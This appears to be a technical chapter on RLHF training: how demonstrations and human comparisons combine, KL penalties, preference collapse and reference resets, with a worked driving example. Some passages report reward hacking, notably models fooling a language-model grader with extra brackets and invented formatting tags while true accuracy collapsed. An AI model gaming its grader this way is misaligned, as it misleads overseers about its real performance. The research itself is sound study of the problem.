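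The sources of both kinds of data have changed. For many tasks, a verifiable reward has replaced the comparisons. A program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether software passes its tests, so nobody has to judge which of two attempts is better. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains that this is appealing because a learned judge is itself a model, and a bad answer can still get a high score from it. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a common compromise, in which developers use a verifiable reward wherever an objective check exists and a learned reward model for the remaining prompts.

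Even the stage called "reinforcement learning from human feedback" may involve no new human feedback. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a reward model that another group released. When training the policy, it uses the prompts from a well-known set of human comparisons but not the comparisons themselves. It also needs a separate penalty on long answers. The people whose feedback trained such a reward model have never seen the policy it is now training, and the frozen Atari reward models failed in the same situation.

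Models write many of the demonstrations as well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 produced most of those for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models. Jiang and colleagues found a steady shift toward model-written demonstrations in research published from 2023 to 2025. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning data that include successful solutions from preliminary reinforcement learning runs. The reward is used to select these demonstrations, so the two sources conflict little by the time training begins.

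That agreement depends on how the demonstrations are filtered. For one phase of fine-tuning, the K2-Horizon developers kept every generated example without checking whether it was correct, so the policy may have learned to imitate answers that a verifiable reward would reject. In three of the K2-Horizon models, fine-tuning also came after reinforcement learning, so the demonstrations shaped the policy last. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another large model, describes a more selective approach, which kept the mistakes in recorded attempts at coding and other multi-step tasks but left them out of the loss. The model could then learn how to recover from an error without learning to make it. Developers of a driving policy could do the same by recording a skid and cloning only the steering that ended it.

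Some pipelines add a last stage called on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained writes its own answers and one or more teacher models give the probability that they would have written each word. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Distillation then replaces the reinforcement learning stage that used to mix all the subjects. The GLM-5 developers use distillation to recover skills that the model lost between stages, with earlier versions of the model as teachers. They had dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks because the model improved faster without it, so distillation helps preserve skills that the penalty might have protected.

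### Do people prefer what people wrote?

Researchers can test whether demonstrations and comparisons disagree by asking raters to judge the demonstrations themselves. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, two years before InstructGPT. They trained models to imitate the short summaries that Reddit users had added to about 123,000 of their own posts. Hired raters then made almost 65,000 comparisons between summaries, some written by models and some by the original posters. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used PPO with a KL penalty to train the policy against it.

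| Model | How often raters preferred its summary to the poster's |
|---|---|
| About 13 billion parameters, demonstrations only | 43% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, demonstrations and comparisons | 61% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, demonstrations and comparisons, adjusted for length | about 65% |

The first row is roughly what one would expect from a good imitator, whose summaries are a little worse than the originals. The other two rows are harder to reconcile with the idea that demonstrations show what people want. The models had learned to write longer summaries, which raters tended to like, so the last figure would be about 5 points higher without the adjustment for length. On a separate seven-point scale, raters gave the top score to 45 percent of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries and to 23 percent of the posters' own.

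The same figures show how often the Atari study's automatic labeling would have been wrong for summaries. If software had labeled every poster's summary as better than the model's, it would have disagreed with the raters 43 percent of the time for the large imitator and 61 percent of the time for the small model that had learned from comparisons. Most of the labels would therefore have been wrong for the better model.

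The writers and the raters disagreed partly because they were doing different jobs. The raters judged how well a summary would inform somebody who couldn't read the post. Posters added their summaries beneath the full text, so they had no particular reason to think of such a reader. In one example, a young man asks for advice about his first date, a trip to the beach, and mentions that he once had a girlfriend for three years without going on any dates. His own summary calls it a first date after three years in a relationship. The model's summary says that it is his first ever date, that he will cycle to the beach, and that he is nervous and excited. The model's version is plainly more useful to somebody who hasn't read the post.

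The result was similar for news articles, where raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary in a widely used dataset. Stiennon and colleagues checked this by hand and mostly agreed with the raters. In both cases the researchers used existing demonstrations, and they say they couldn't afford to collect as many high-quality ones for comparison. The study is therefore good evidence that convenient demonstrations can conflict with people's judgments, but much weaker evidence about demonstrations written carefully to the raters' own standard.

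Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far the policy could safely move from the imitator. They trained policies with different KL weights, using an early version of their reward model. Raters judged that policies that moved a moderate distance wrote better summaries. Policies that moved further wrote worse ones, even though the reward model predicted that people would like them more, and at the extreme its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The reward model had learned from a fairly narrow range of summaries and was unreliable outside it. Because it could reliably score only summaries like the imitator's, engineers have a reason to keep the policy near the demonstrations, even though raters liked the imitator's summaries less than the alternatives.

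Meta's report on its chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), suggests why the same people might teach a model better by judging answers than by writing them. Annotators differ a lot in how they write, and a cloned model learns the whole range, including the worst answers. It also can't outperform the best writers. The report suggests that annotators differ less when they compare two answers, and that they can recognize an answer better than any they could write. It likens this to people who can appreciate a painting without being able to paint. Reinforcement learning then gradually removed the worst answers from the model's output.

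Meta acted on this view. It stopped at 27,540 written demonstrations and collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about fifty for each demonstration. It did so partly because, in a check of 180 examples, the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as those the annotators had written. But that check is small, and the report calls judging "arguably less subject to discrepancy" without measuring how consistent the same annotators were at writing and at judging.

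The Llama 2 developers also came closer than most to the continuous judging used in the Atari experiments. They collected comparisons in weekly batches and had the latest models write the answers, because a reward model becomes less accurate when the policy's answers differ from the ones in the reward model's training data. Changing the policy also weakened some of its skills. For example, the third version trained with human feedback was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. The developers fixed this by adding the best answers from all previous versions to the training data, where they in effect became new demonstrations.

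The GLM-5 report observes that when models generate all the answers used in training, the results drift towards recognizably machine-made text, often wordy and formulaic. The developers therefore added answers from expert human writers as anchors for style and quality. Comparisons had been used in 2020 to correct weak human writing, but by 2026 developers were using human writing to correct a weakness in training that relied on model-written answers and automated rewards. The report does not count how often raters would prefer the human version, so its evidence is weaker than that of Stiennon and colleagues.

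### Agents in a simulated house

A language model can answer the same prompt twice, so the judge can compare the two answers directly. Robots lack this convenience because two attempts at a household task soon diverge, and the judge ends up comparing unlike things.

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) trained agents in the Playhouse, a simulated home full of toys and furniture. In the demonstrations, one person gave instructions or asked questions ("Lift the basket ball", "Where is the bed?") and a second person carried them out or answered. Behavioural cloning on the second person's actions and words produced an agent that was often competent. People then gave the agent instructions, and raters watched recordings and marked the moments when it made progress towards the goal or moved away from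 it. The team collected about 5.1 million marks on nearly 365,000 episodes, some of which had people in the agent's role.

The team turned the marks into comparisons between two moments of the same episode. If a rater marks progress between the tenth second and the fifteenth, the reward model should give the later moment a higher score. The Bradley–Terry model applies as before, with moments in place of clips. The agent's reward at each step is the change in this score, so it gets a reward as soon as it picks up the right toy.

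For reinforcement learning, the program recreated the start of a recorded episode and replayed the person's instructions while the agent acted freely. Half of each batch of data still came from the human demonstrations, with a cloning loss, and half came from the agent's own behaviour, with the learned reward. A KL penalty also kept the agent close to the original clone, but the team found that it needed this only for deciding when to speak, and even there the weight was just 0.001. The Playhouse agents therefore resemble the Atari program more than InstructGPT, because it was mainly continued imitation that kept them close to the demonstrations.

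In live tests, people judged the agent successful in 89 percent of interactions. That is 92 or 93 percent of the rate for human players (the paper gives both figures), which implies that human players succeeded about 96 percent of the time. The clone did significantly worse. On one scripted test, placing one object next to another, cloning stopped helping after about 700,000 updates, and adding the learned reward roughly doubled the success rate. The agent also beat a clone with more than twice as many parameters, so the extra training helped more than making the clone that much larger.

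Another baseline agent received true rewards, computed by hand-written rules, for six simple tasks. It did well on those tasks but badly on instructions that people had made up themselves, where the agent with the learned reward did much better. For open-ended requests, an approximate reward learned from people was therefore more useful than an exact reward for other tasks.

After two rounds of collecting marks, updating the reward model and retraining, the agent scored better than people at building a tower, even though it had continued to imitate demonstrations. The Enduro result had suggested that permanent imitation could limit a program's performance. The difference may be partly due to the loss, since ordinary cloning doesn't require the demonstrator's action to score higher than the alternatives by a fixed margin, or to the demonstrators' skill at the task. The published baselines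 can't separate these explanations because none of them uses the learned reward without cloning.

The Playhouse is also only a mild test of conflict between the demonstrations and the learned reward, because the human players were trying to follow instructions and the raters were marking whether the agent followed them. The team notes that the marks could still mislead, since raters tend to judge what is happening at the moment. An agent may learn to avoid a step that usually counts as a mistake, even when that step is the only way to reach the goal. A recording of a person taking that step would then contradict the reward.

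### A robot policy with a new preference

In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt a robot's policy to a preference they had deliberately chosen to conflict with its demonstrations. They used a diffusion policy, which produces a short sequence of movements by starting with random numbers and removing the noise in many small steps. They first trained it to clone human demonstrations of two simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block onto a target with a round tool (Push-T), and stacking a red block on a green one with a robot arm.

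The researchers then added three preferences, one at a time: keeping the tool out of a forbidden area in Push-T, putting the red block closer to the centre of the green one, and lining up the blocks' edges. For each preference, a person compared 1,024 pairs of single moments from the cloned policy's attempts. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used PPO to train the policy on that reward, with a KL penalty for diverging from the clone.

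| Preference | Before fine-tuning | After | Task success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the forbidden area | 0% of attempts | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Centre the blocks (final distance) | 3.91 cm | 0.94 cm | 88% | 92% |
| Align the blocks (final angle) | 33.0° | 21.2° | 88% | 96% |

(The paper describes the first row as the share of attempts that entered the area, but its other results make sense only if the figures count attempts that avoided it.)

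The stacking preferences agreed with the task, since a well-centred block is less likely to fall, and success rose. The forbidden area got in the way of the task, so the policy learned to take a detour, needed about 120 steps instead of 58, and failed more often. It still succeeded nine times in ten and obeyed the new preference in every attempt. This is a good result for the design, though the evidence comes only from simulation and the only baseline is the original clone.

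In Push-T, the KL weight determined how much of the old behaviour survived. With a large weight, the policy barely changed and kept going where the person didn't want it to go. It followed the reward model closely when the weight was small, but its success at pushing the block dropped sharply, so the researchers had to find a value in between. The weight's effect was less regular for the stacking preferences, and the researchers offer no general rule for setting it.

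The reason for the drop complicates the simple account in which demonstrations supply competence and comparisons define its purpose. The comparisons in Push-T concerned only the tool's position, so the learned reward did not depend on the block or the target, and a policy could have earned a high score by keeping the tool in a safe corner. Only the demonstrations contained the task's goal, which reached the final policy through the starting weights and the KL penalty. Likewise, if the invented driver's comparisons had covered only speed, the car would have depended on the recorded trips to learn to reach a destination.

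The clone also limited what the person could teach, because the moments the person compared came from its attempts. The reward model's scores stayed near zero in places the clone rarely visited, since the person had given no opinion about those places.

The systems differ most in the last column of this table:

| System | Job of the demonstrations | Job of the comparisons | What keeps the policy near the demonstrations |
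|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues' Atari program | Train the policy before and during reinforcement learning | Train the reward model throughout | Margin loss on the expert's moves |
| Stiennon and colleagues' summarizer | Train the starting policy; also appear among the options raters compare | Train the reward model in large batches | KL penalty |
| Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT | Train the starting policy | Train the reward model; help select the starting policy | KL penalty |
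| The Interactive Agents Team's Playhouse agents | Train the policy before and during reinforcement learning | Train the reward model, from marks within an episode | Continued cloning; a small KL penalty on when to speak |
| Chen and colleagues' robot policy | Train the starting policy and supply the goal of the task | Train a reward for the new preference only | KL penalty, with a weight tuned by hand |

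## Does a penalty for leaving the demonstrated behaviour put the demonstrations back into the objective?

In the Push-T experiment, the weight on the KL penalty, β, determined how much of the cloned behaviour survived. We can calculate this effect exactly if we assume that training finds the best possible policy under the penalty. In that case, the cloned policy acts as a second reward, and β sets how much it counts relative to the reward learned from comparisons.

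### The best policy under the penalty

For a single situation, the objective is the average, over the behaviours y that the policy produces, of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y)). We can write r(y) as β log e<sup>r(y)/β</sup> and combine the logarithms:

$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

The top of the fraction would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all behaviours. Dividing by its sum, Z, gives one:

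$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective now equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give this proof in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and credit the formula to earlier work. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the formula is also the foundation of direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

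The invented driver's clone drives carefully one time in ten, and the reward learned from the comparisons is log 4 higher for careful driving than for fast driving. The formula therefore gives odds of careful to fast driving of 1/9 times 4<sup>1/β</sup>.

| β | Odds, careful to fast | Trips driven carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 0.63 | even | 50% |
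| 0.5 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 0.39 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.1 | about 117,000 to 1 | over 99.99% |

The driver's trips and choices are the same in every row, but an engineer who lowers β from 1 to 0.5 turns a car that usually drives fast into one that usually drives carefully.

### Demonstrations as a second reward

Taking logarithms of the formula and multiplying by β gives

$$\beta\log\pi^*(y)=r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)-\beta\log Z$$

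The last term is the same for every behaviour, so behaviours differ only in the sum of the first two. The first is the reward learned from comparisons, and the second rewards doing what the demonstrator did often. The penalized objective equals the average of this sum plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its behaviour is. In the driver's case, the reward from comparisons is 1.39 higher for careful driving, and the term from demonstrations is β times 2.20 higher for fast driving. When β is 1, the sum is 0.81 higher for fast driving.

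Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*. Their argument uses the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. For any set of demonstrations, there is a reward whose softmax matches how often the demonstrator chose each action. The cloned policy implies this reward, although cloning never computes it. Li and colleagues show that the standard pipeline, run to its optimum, produces a policy equal to the softmax of the sum of this implied reward and the reward learned from comparisons.

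Their version fits the reward model with the same β that it uses in the penalty. The two cancel, so the driver's car would be careful on 31 percent of trips whatever β was. Engineers normally fit the reward model without β and choose the penalty weight afterwards, which is why β matters in the table above.

Neither version accounts for the amount of data. In the single-likelihood design, ten trips with fifty comparisons gave a different answer from ten trips with ten comparisons. Here only the proportions matter, so ten trips have the same influence as ten thousand if nine in ten are fast in both sets. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with two equally good behaviours and β set to 1. In the first case, 100 demonstrations are split evenly and 10 comparisons favour the first behaviour by six to four. In the second, 10 demonstrations favour the first behaviour by six to four and 100 comparisons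 are split evenly. The pipeline gives the first behaviour a probability of 60 percent both times, because it gives full weight to a chance imbalance in the smaller sample. Pooling the counts, as their joint method does here, gives 51 percent.

The formula doesn't account for the quality of the demonstrations either, so it is the same whether the driver sped out of habit, haste or good judgment. In real training, both amount and quality matter indirectly, since poor or scarce data make the clone or reward model less accurate, but nothing in the objective reduces the weight of the less reliable source. The penalty also favors the clone's usual choice more strongly when the clone is more one-sided. If the clone drove fast 99 times in 100, β would have to fall to 0.30 before the policy chose both styles equally often. Training a clone for many passes over the same demonstrations, as OpenAI did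 for InstructGPT, could strengthen the penalty's effect in this way if it makes the model more certain of its usual answers.

If the reference policy never uses a style, the trained policy won't use it either for any positive β, because the formula multiplies the reference policy's probability by a finite factor. Li and colleagues simulated this with 50 actions of almost equal value. They drew 2,000 demonstrations that left out the last few actions, and 200 comparisons for every pair of actions, about 245,000 in all. The missing actions should have had about a tenth of the total probability, but the pipeline gave them none and gave the other actions too much.

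An exact zero is an idealization. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that language models usually give every next word some probability, though a whole answer can still be astronomically unlikely. The reward gap needed to overcome this is β times the log-odds against the answer. Suppose that the reference policy makes one answer 10<sup>30</sup> times less likely than its rival. With β at 0.1, a tie requires a reward gap of 6.9, which means that judges would have to prefer the unlikely answer 999 times in 1,000. With β at 1, the gap would be 69, far more than any realistic number of comparisons could establish. (Whether training would ever come across such an answer is a separate problem, and it remains when β is zero.)

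### A prior that more evidence doesn't outweigh

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give the formula a Bayesian interpretation in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The optimal policy has the form of a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and e<sup>r/β</sup> as the evidence. They also show that maximizing the penalized objective is the same as minimizing the policy's KL divergence from this updated distribution. Variational inference uses the same minimization to approximate distributions that are too complicated to compute.

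In DemPref, the prior was over possible rewards, so enough answers from the person could outweigh a misleading demonstration. In the KL-penalized objective, the prior is over behaviours, and all the comparisons together enter through a single factor. A thousand more comparisons would make the reward estimate more accurate, but wouldn't give it more weight against the prior. If the true reward gap is log 4 and β is 1, the car will still drive carefully on 31 percent of trips, however many clips the driver judges.

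The interpretation therefore explains where the demonstrations enter the objective, but it doesn't justify the weight they are given. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it currently offers little guidance for choices such as the value of β. The interpretation also treats the frequency of a behaviour as a reason to expect it in the final policy. That is sensible for grammar, since sentences people never write are mostly bad. It is harder to justify for speeding, where the driver's later choices suggest that the common behaviour is the wrong one.

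### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues ask whether a trained language model expresses opinions in the same proportions as the people who judged its answers. In their example, a restaurant chain is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, and the right decision may depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. To separate this question from errors in the reward model, they assume that the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

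When β is 1, the optimal policy multiplies the judges' odds by the reference policy's odds. The result matches the judges' odds only if the reference policy gives both answers equal probability. In the driver's case, a reference policy with equal probabilities would lead to careful driving on 80 percent of trips, while the cloned one leads to careful driving on 31 percent. If the reference policy gives almost all the probability to one answer, the final policy does too, almost regardless of what the judges prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

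Xiao and colleagues looked for this imbalance in two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two answers and calculated how likely the reference policy was to produce one rather than the other. The result was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. But these are probabilities of exact wordings, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain much of the imbalance, because the probability of a text shrinks with every added word. A model could be extremely unlikely to write one particular paragraph in favour of tea and still recommend tea half the time. The measurement shows that the penalty can easily outweigh the reward when comparing two texts, but it is weak evidence about how one-sided the opinions in the model's answers are.

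Raheja and Pochhi use the same name for what happens without a penalty, when the policy always gives the answer with the highest reward. This can also remove minority views. Xiao and colleagues show that reward maximization alone would turn a 51-to-49 split into 100 to 0. A large β favours the demonstrators' habits, but a small one has nearly the same effect as no penalty. At a β of 0.1, a 70 percent majority among the judges becomes more than 99 percent of the policy's answers, even if the reference policy favours neither answer.

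Whether either effect counts as a bias depends on the goal. Xiao and colleagues want a policy to match the proportions in people's preferences only where there is no single correct answer. A passenger who prefers careful driving in four clips out of five probably doesn't want a car that speeds on one trip in five. If so, the policy should maximize the reward, and the penalty still biases it, because at β = 1 the policy drives fast 69 percent of the time.

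Changing how the penalty measures distance doesn't solve the problem. The KL divergence is one of the f-divergences, which all measure distance through the ratio of the new policy's probability for each behaviour to the reference policy's. With any of them, the reward determines that ratio. The new probability is the ratio times the reference policy's probability, so the reference policy still affects the result. Xiao and colleagues find that the other f-divergences are worse in one respect, because they distort people's proportions even when β is 1 and the reference policy is uniform.

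They solve this by removing the reference policy and rewarding the model for varied outputs. The new objective is the average of r(y) − log π(y), where the average of −log π(y) is the policy's entropy. The policy that maximizes it is the softmax of the learned reward alone, which would make the car careful on exactly 80 percent of trips. They prove that no other regularizer gives this result, apart from adding terms that don't affect the optimum.

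This objective failed on real text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model's text is at each word, and low values usually indicate fluent writing. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of about 7 with the KL penalty and 2,344 with the new objective. Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose much less, from 5.48 to 7.15, but one of its answers just repeated the word "thank" over and over. Nearly all possible strings of words are nonsense, and the reward model had never learned to score nonsense low, so an objective that rewards variety led the policy to give nonsense some probability.

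Xiao and colleagues therefore brought the reference policy back as a filter. Their revised objective applies the entropy term to answers whose probability under the reference policy is above a threshold, and the usual KL penalty to the rest. The reference policy helps determine which answers are sensible, while the reward alone should determine the choice among those that pass. This is close to the original aim of the separate-roles design.

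They measured success by the average divergence between the policy's relative preference for two answers and the reward model's. With β at 1, it fell by about 29 percent on Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57. The best improvement they highlight on OPT-1.3B, with β at 0.1, was about 41 percent, from 1.16 to 0.68, but a good deal of mismatch remained in both cases. On Llama-2-7B, the average answer also grew from 108 to 254 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model's text became less varied, which is surprising for a method that rewards variety. Because the experiment compared the policy with the reward model, it doesn't show that people would find their views better represented.

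### Why engineers want the pull

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty also guards against the policy exploiting errors in the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes it as keeping the policy in the region where the reward model was trained and where the language is known to be reasonable. The 2020 summarization study showed how unreliable a reward model can be outside that region. Demonstrations can also contain information that the comparisons leave out, such as the task's goal in Push-T. An engineer with good demonstrations and a doubtful reward model may well want the policy to follow the demonstrations in some cases where the two conflict.

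Korbak and colleagues give another reason for the penalty, which applies even when the reward and exploration are perfect. Maximizing reward alone makes a language model lose its variety and the information about uncertainty in its probabilities.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested the first defence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models with three kinds of reward: a reward model learned from comparisons, a language model that graded answers to school mathematics problems, and a rule that checked those answers. For the learned reward model, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the comparisons and also judged the final answers against reference answers. The table gives one model size for each kind of reward.

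| | Learned reward: wins against reference answers (3B) | Language-model grader: true accuracy (1.5B) | Rule-based reward: accuracy (0.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% | 52.1% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% | 44.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 67.8% | 56.2% |

The defence holds where the reward is easy to fool. Without a penalty, models learned to confuse the grader with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the 1.5B model's true accuracy collapsed. With the learned reward and with the grader, the KL penalty worked better than no penalty at every size tested. With the rule-based reward, it reduced accuracy at both sizes, though only by half a point for the larger model. This fits the decision of some developers, including GLM-5's, to drop the penalty when training on reasoning tasks.

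Gradient regularization, in the table's last row, penalizes the policy for settling where a small change in its parameters would sharply change its reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that sharp peaks in reward are often errors, because two answers with nearly the same meaning shouldn't get very different scores. This penalty doesn't refer to the cloned policy, but it gave better results than the KL penalty at every model size and with every kind of reward they tested. They acknowledge that it could fail if the reward model were wrong over a broad, flat region, and the largest model they tried had only 3 billion parameters. Their results still suggest that engineers can guard against reward errors without also rewarding imitation.

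An earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) summarizes it, a KL penalty let a policy earn more of the learned reward at a given distance from its starting point, but no more of the true reward. Stopping early at the same distance would have earned as much true reward. Stopping early also keeps the policy close to the demonstrations, so it offers similar protection from over-optimizing the learned reward, with a similar pull toward the demonstrated behaviour.

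The defence is weakest in cases like the driver's. The penalty is the same for any equally large shift in probability, whether the shift exploits a flaw in the reward model or moves the policy towards something the person asked for. The driver compared many clips of both styles, so the reward model should be reliable about them. The penalty still favours fast driving, only because it was common on the recorded trips.

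### Lowering β

The engineer could choose a smaller β. Any value below 0.63 makes careful driving the majority, and at 0.1 the demonstrations hardly affect the choice of style. But the engineer would have to know that the comparisons are a better guide to style than the demonstrations. If the demonstrators drove fast because they knew something about the road that a short clip can't show, lowering β would make the car drive worse.

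The same β also applies in every situation, so setting it to correct a bad habit on one road weakens the protection against reward errors on all the others. That setting can also make the policy somewhat worse at the task, as in Push-T.

A weak penalty can also let a fairly good answer that the policy gives often crowd out a better one, because an answer's probability affects how fast training reinforces it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a problem in which the starting policy gives the best answer at least one time in six. Under a basic reinforcement learning method, the average reward rises steadily while the probability of the best answer becomes exponentially small, and recovery takes exponentially many steps.

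A KL penalty towards the starting policy doesn't prevent this. A penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy has a strong effect only after coverage has collapsed. The example is a deliberate worst case, and Huang and colleagues don't measure how often this happens in practice. But the example shows that a low β may fail to produce the policy that the formula predicts, even when the reward is exactly right.

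### Replacing the reference policy

The formula doesn't require the reference policy to be the clone. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that in PPO's original form the reference was typically the policy from the previous step, while developers of language models almost always use the initial fine-tuned model. It argues that the field has neglected the choice of reference model. In the driver's case, an engineer could use a clone that drives each way half the time, and at β = 1 the car would be careful on 80 percent of trips. But to build that clone, the engineer would have to choose to ignore how the driver usually drives.

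A more common approach is to reset the reference during training. The policy trains under the penalty for a while, then the current policy becomes the new reference, and training continues. Huang and colleagues show that if every round reached its optimum, the policy after t rounds would be

$$\pi_t(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the original clone. Each round counts the learned reward once more, but the demonstrations still count only once. With β at 1, the car would be careful on 31 percent of trips after one round, 64 percent after two and 88 percent after three. The prior now fades, though more rounds of training are what outweigh it, and the driver need not provide any more comparisons. A style that the clone never uses stays at zero throughout.

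Ackermann and colleagues showed mathematically that ten rounds at β = 1 with resets have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.1, but they found that resetting and lowering β gave different results in practice. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model in place of human judges. The smallest Pythia model, with a billion parameters, beat the reference summaries 62 percent of the time with a fixed reference policy and 78 percent with resets. No value of β they tried with a fixed reference policy matched the result with resets. Resets also helped in two of the other three models and made almost no difference in the last.

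Real training stops well short of the optimum, so two methods with the same optimum can produce different policies. Ackermann and colleagues found that when they trained long enough after each reset, the policy settled in a flatter region where the reward model was more accurate. But in their later experiments on general instructions, resets did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty at one model size and worse at two. For the 3B model, resets scored 49 percent and the KL penalty scored 53 percent.

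Other recent results also favour resets, with some limits. *ARMOR* (2026), a training method for reasoning models, reached a higher peak with resets every 80, 120 or 160 steps than with none. It still did better when the first reference was a good version of the model rather than one whose performance had already declined. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports a substantial drop in performance when resets and the KL penalty were removed together, so the drop can't be attributed to either one alone.

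Huang and colleagues explain why resets could help beyond weakening the pull. Each round can use a strong penalty, which keeps the steps small and protects coverage. Together, the rounds can still move the policy a long way. They prove that several simplified versions of current training methods then reach a nearly optimal policy without the exponential delay. But their proofs assume that the reward is correct. A reset removes the link to the behaviour that people originally compared, so unless people also judge the newer behaviour, each round relies more on the reward model's predictions about behaviour that nobody has judged.

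## Do comparisons alone really define the reward?

The calculations with the KL penalty treated the reward as fixed by comparisons alone. This is true of the reward model's training loss, which contains no demonstrations unless engineers add automatic labels, as in one variant of the Atari study. But the reward model also has to score behaviour that nobody compared, and demonstrations can have a large effect on those scores.

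### Behaviour that nobody compared

Suppose the invented driver's car has a third style, which is to trundle along behind a bus. The cloned policy almost never does this, so no clip shows it. The driver has made ten comparisons between careful and fast, and picked careful in eight. The reward model's training maximizes

$$8\log\sigma(r_{\text{careful}}-r_{\text{fast}})+2\log\sigma(r_{\text{fast}}-r_{\text{careful}})$$

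where σ(z) = 1/(1+e<sup>−z</sup>), the Bradley–Terry formula. As before, the best fit puts careful 1.39 above fast. The reward for following the bus doesn't appear, so it could be a million or minus a million and the fit would be equally good.

A neural network will still give the bus a score, because it calculates scores from features of the behaviour. One network might learn that slower is better, and another that a bigger gap to the vehicle in front is better.

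| | Careful | Fast | Behind the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 30 mph | 50 mph | 10 mph |
| Gap to the vehicle in front | 120 feet | 30 feet | 30 feet |
| Reward, if the network relies on speed | 1.39 | 0 | 2.77 |
| Reward, if the network relies on the gap | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks fit the driver's choices perfectly. The first predicts that the driver would choose the bus over careful driving four times in five, and the second predicts the opposite.

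The demonstrations matter because they shape the policy that produces the clips. If the clone follows a bus once in a thousand trips, 500 random pairs will contain about one clip of it. Even if the clone drives carefully one time in ten, only 18 pairs out of 100 will show one careful trip and one fast trip, and 81 will show two fast trips.

For styles that do appear, having eighteen useful pairs rather than a hundred makes the estimated gap noisier but doesn't bias it, unless the network is too simple to fit every pair and so favours the common ones. Behaviour that is missing altogether is a bigger problem.

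In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reward model's accuracy depends on where its comparisons came from. They fine-tuned a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, on demonstrations, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of a human judge. Then they trained several reward models on different mixtures of the fine-tuned policy's answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The model trained only on the policy's answers correctly ranked 66 percent of pairs from the policy and 63 percent of pairs from UltraFeedback. The model trained only on UltraFeedback answers correctly ranked 59 percent and 76 percent. An even mixture reached 64 percent and 76 percent, so engineers can widen the range of comparisons without losing much accuracy on the policy's own answers.

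Demonstrations would affect the bus's score differently if engineers used them openly as reward data. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model to score each demonstrated answer above one that the current policy writes. With such a method, the driver's habit of never following buses counts as evidence against following them. In the separate-roles design, the habit only keeps bus-following out of the comparisons, so the network scores it by generalizing.

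### The weights a reward model starts with

How a reward model generalizes depends partly on its starting weights, which engineers often copy from the model they fine-tuned on demonstrations. They keep every layer except the last, which turns the network's internal calculations into word probabilities, and replace it with a layer that outputs a single number.

Ouyang and colleagues describe this procedure in the main text of the InstructGPT paper. Their appendix, however, reports that the final reward model started from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets, mostly for historical reasons. They got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the model fine-tuned on demonstrations. So the best-known example of the design doesn't show much influence through copied weights. (They also shifted all the rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero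 on average, which doesn't affect which policy is best.)

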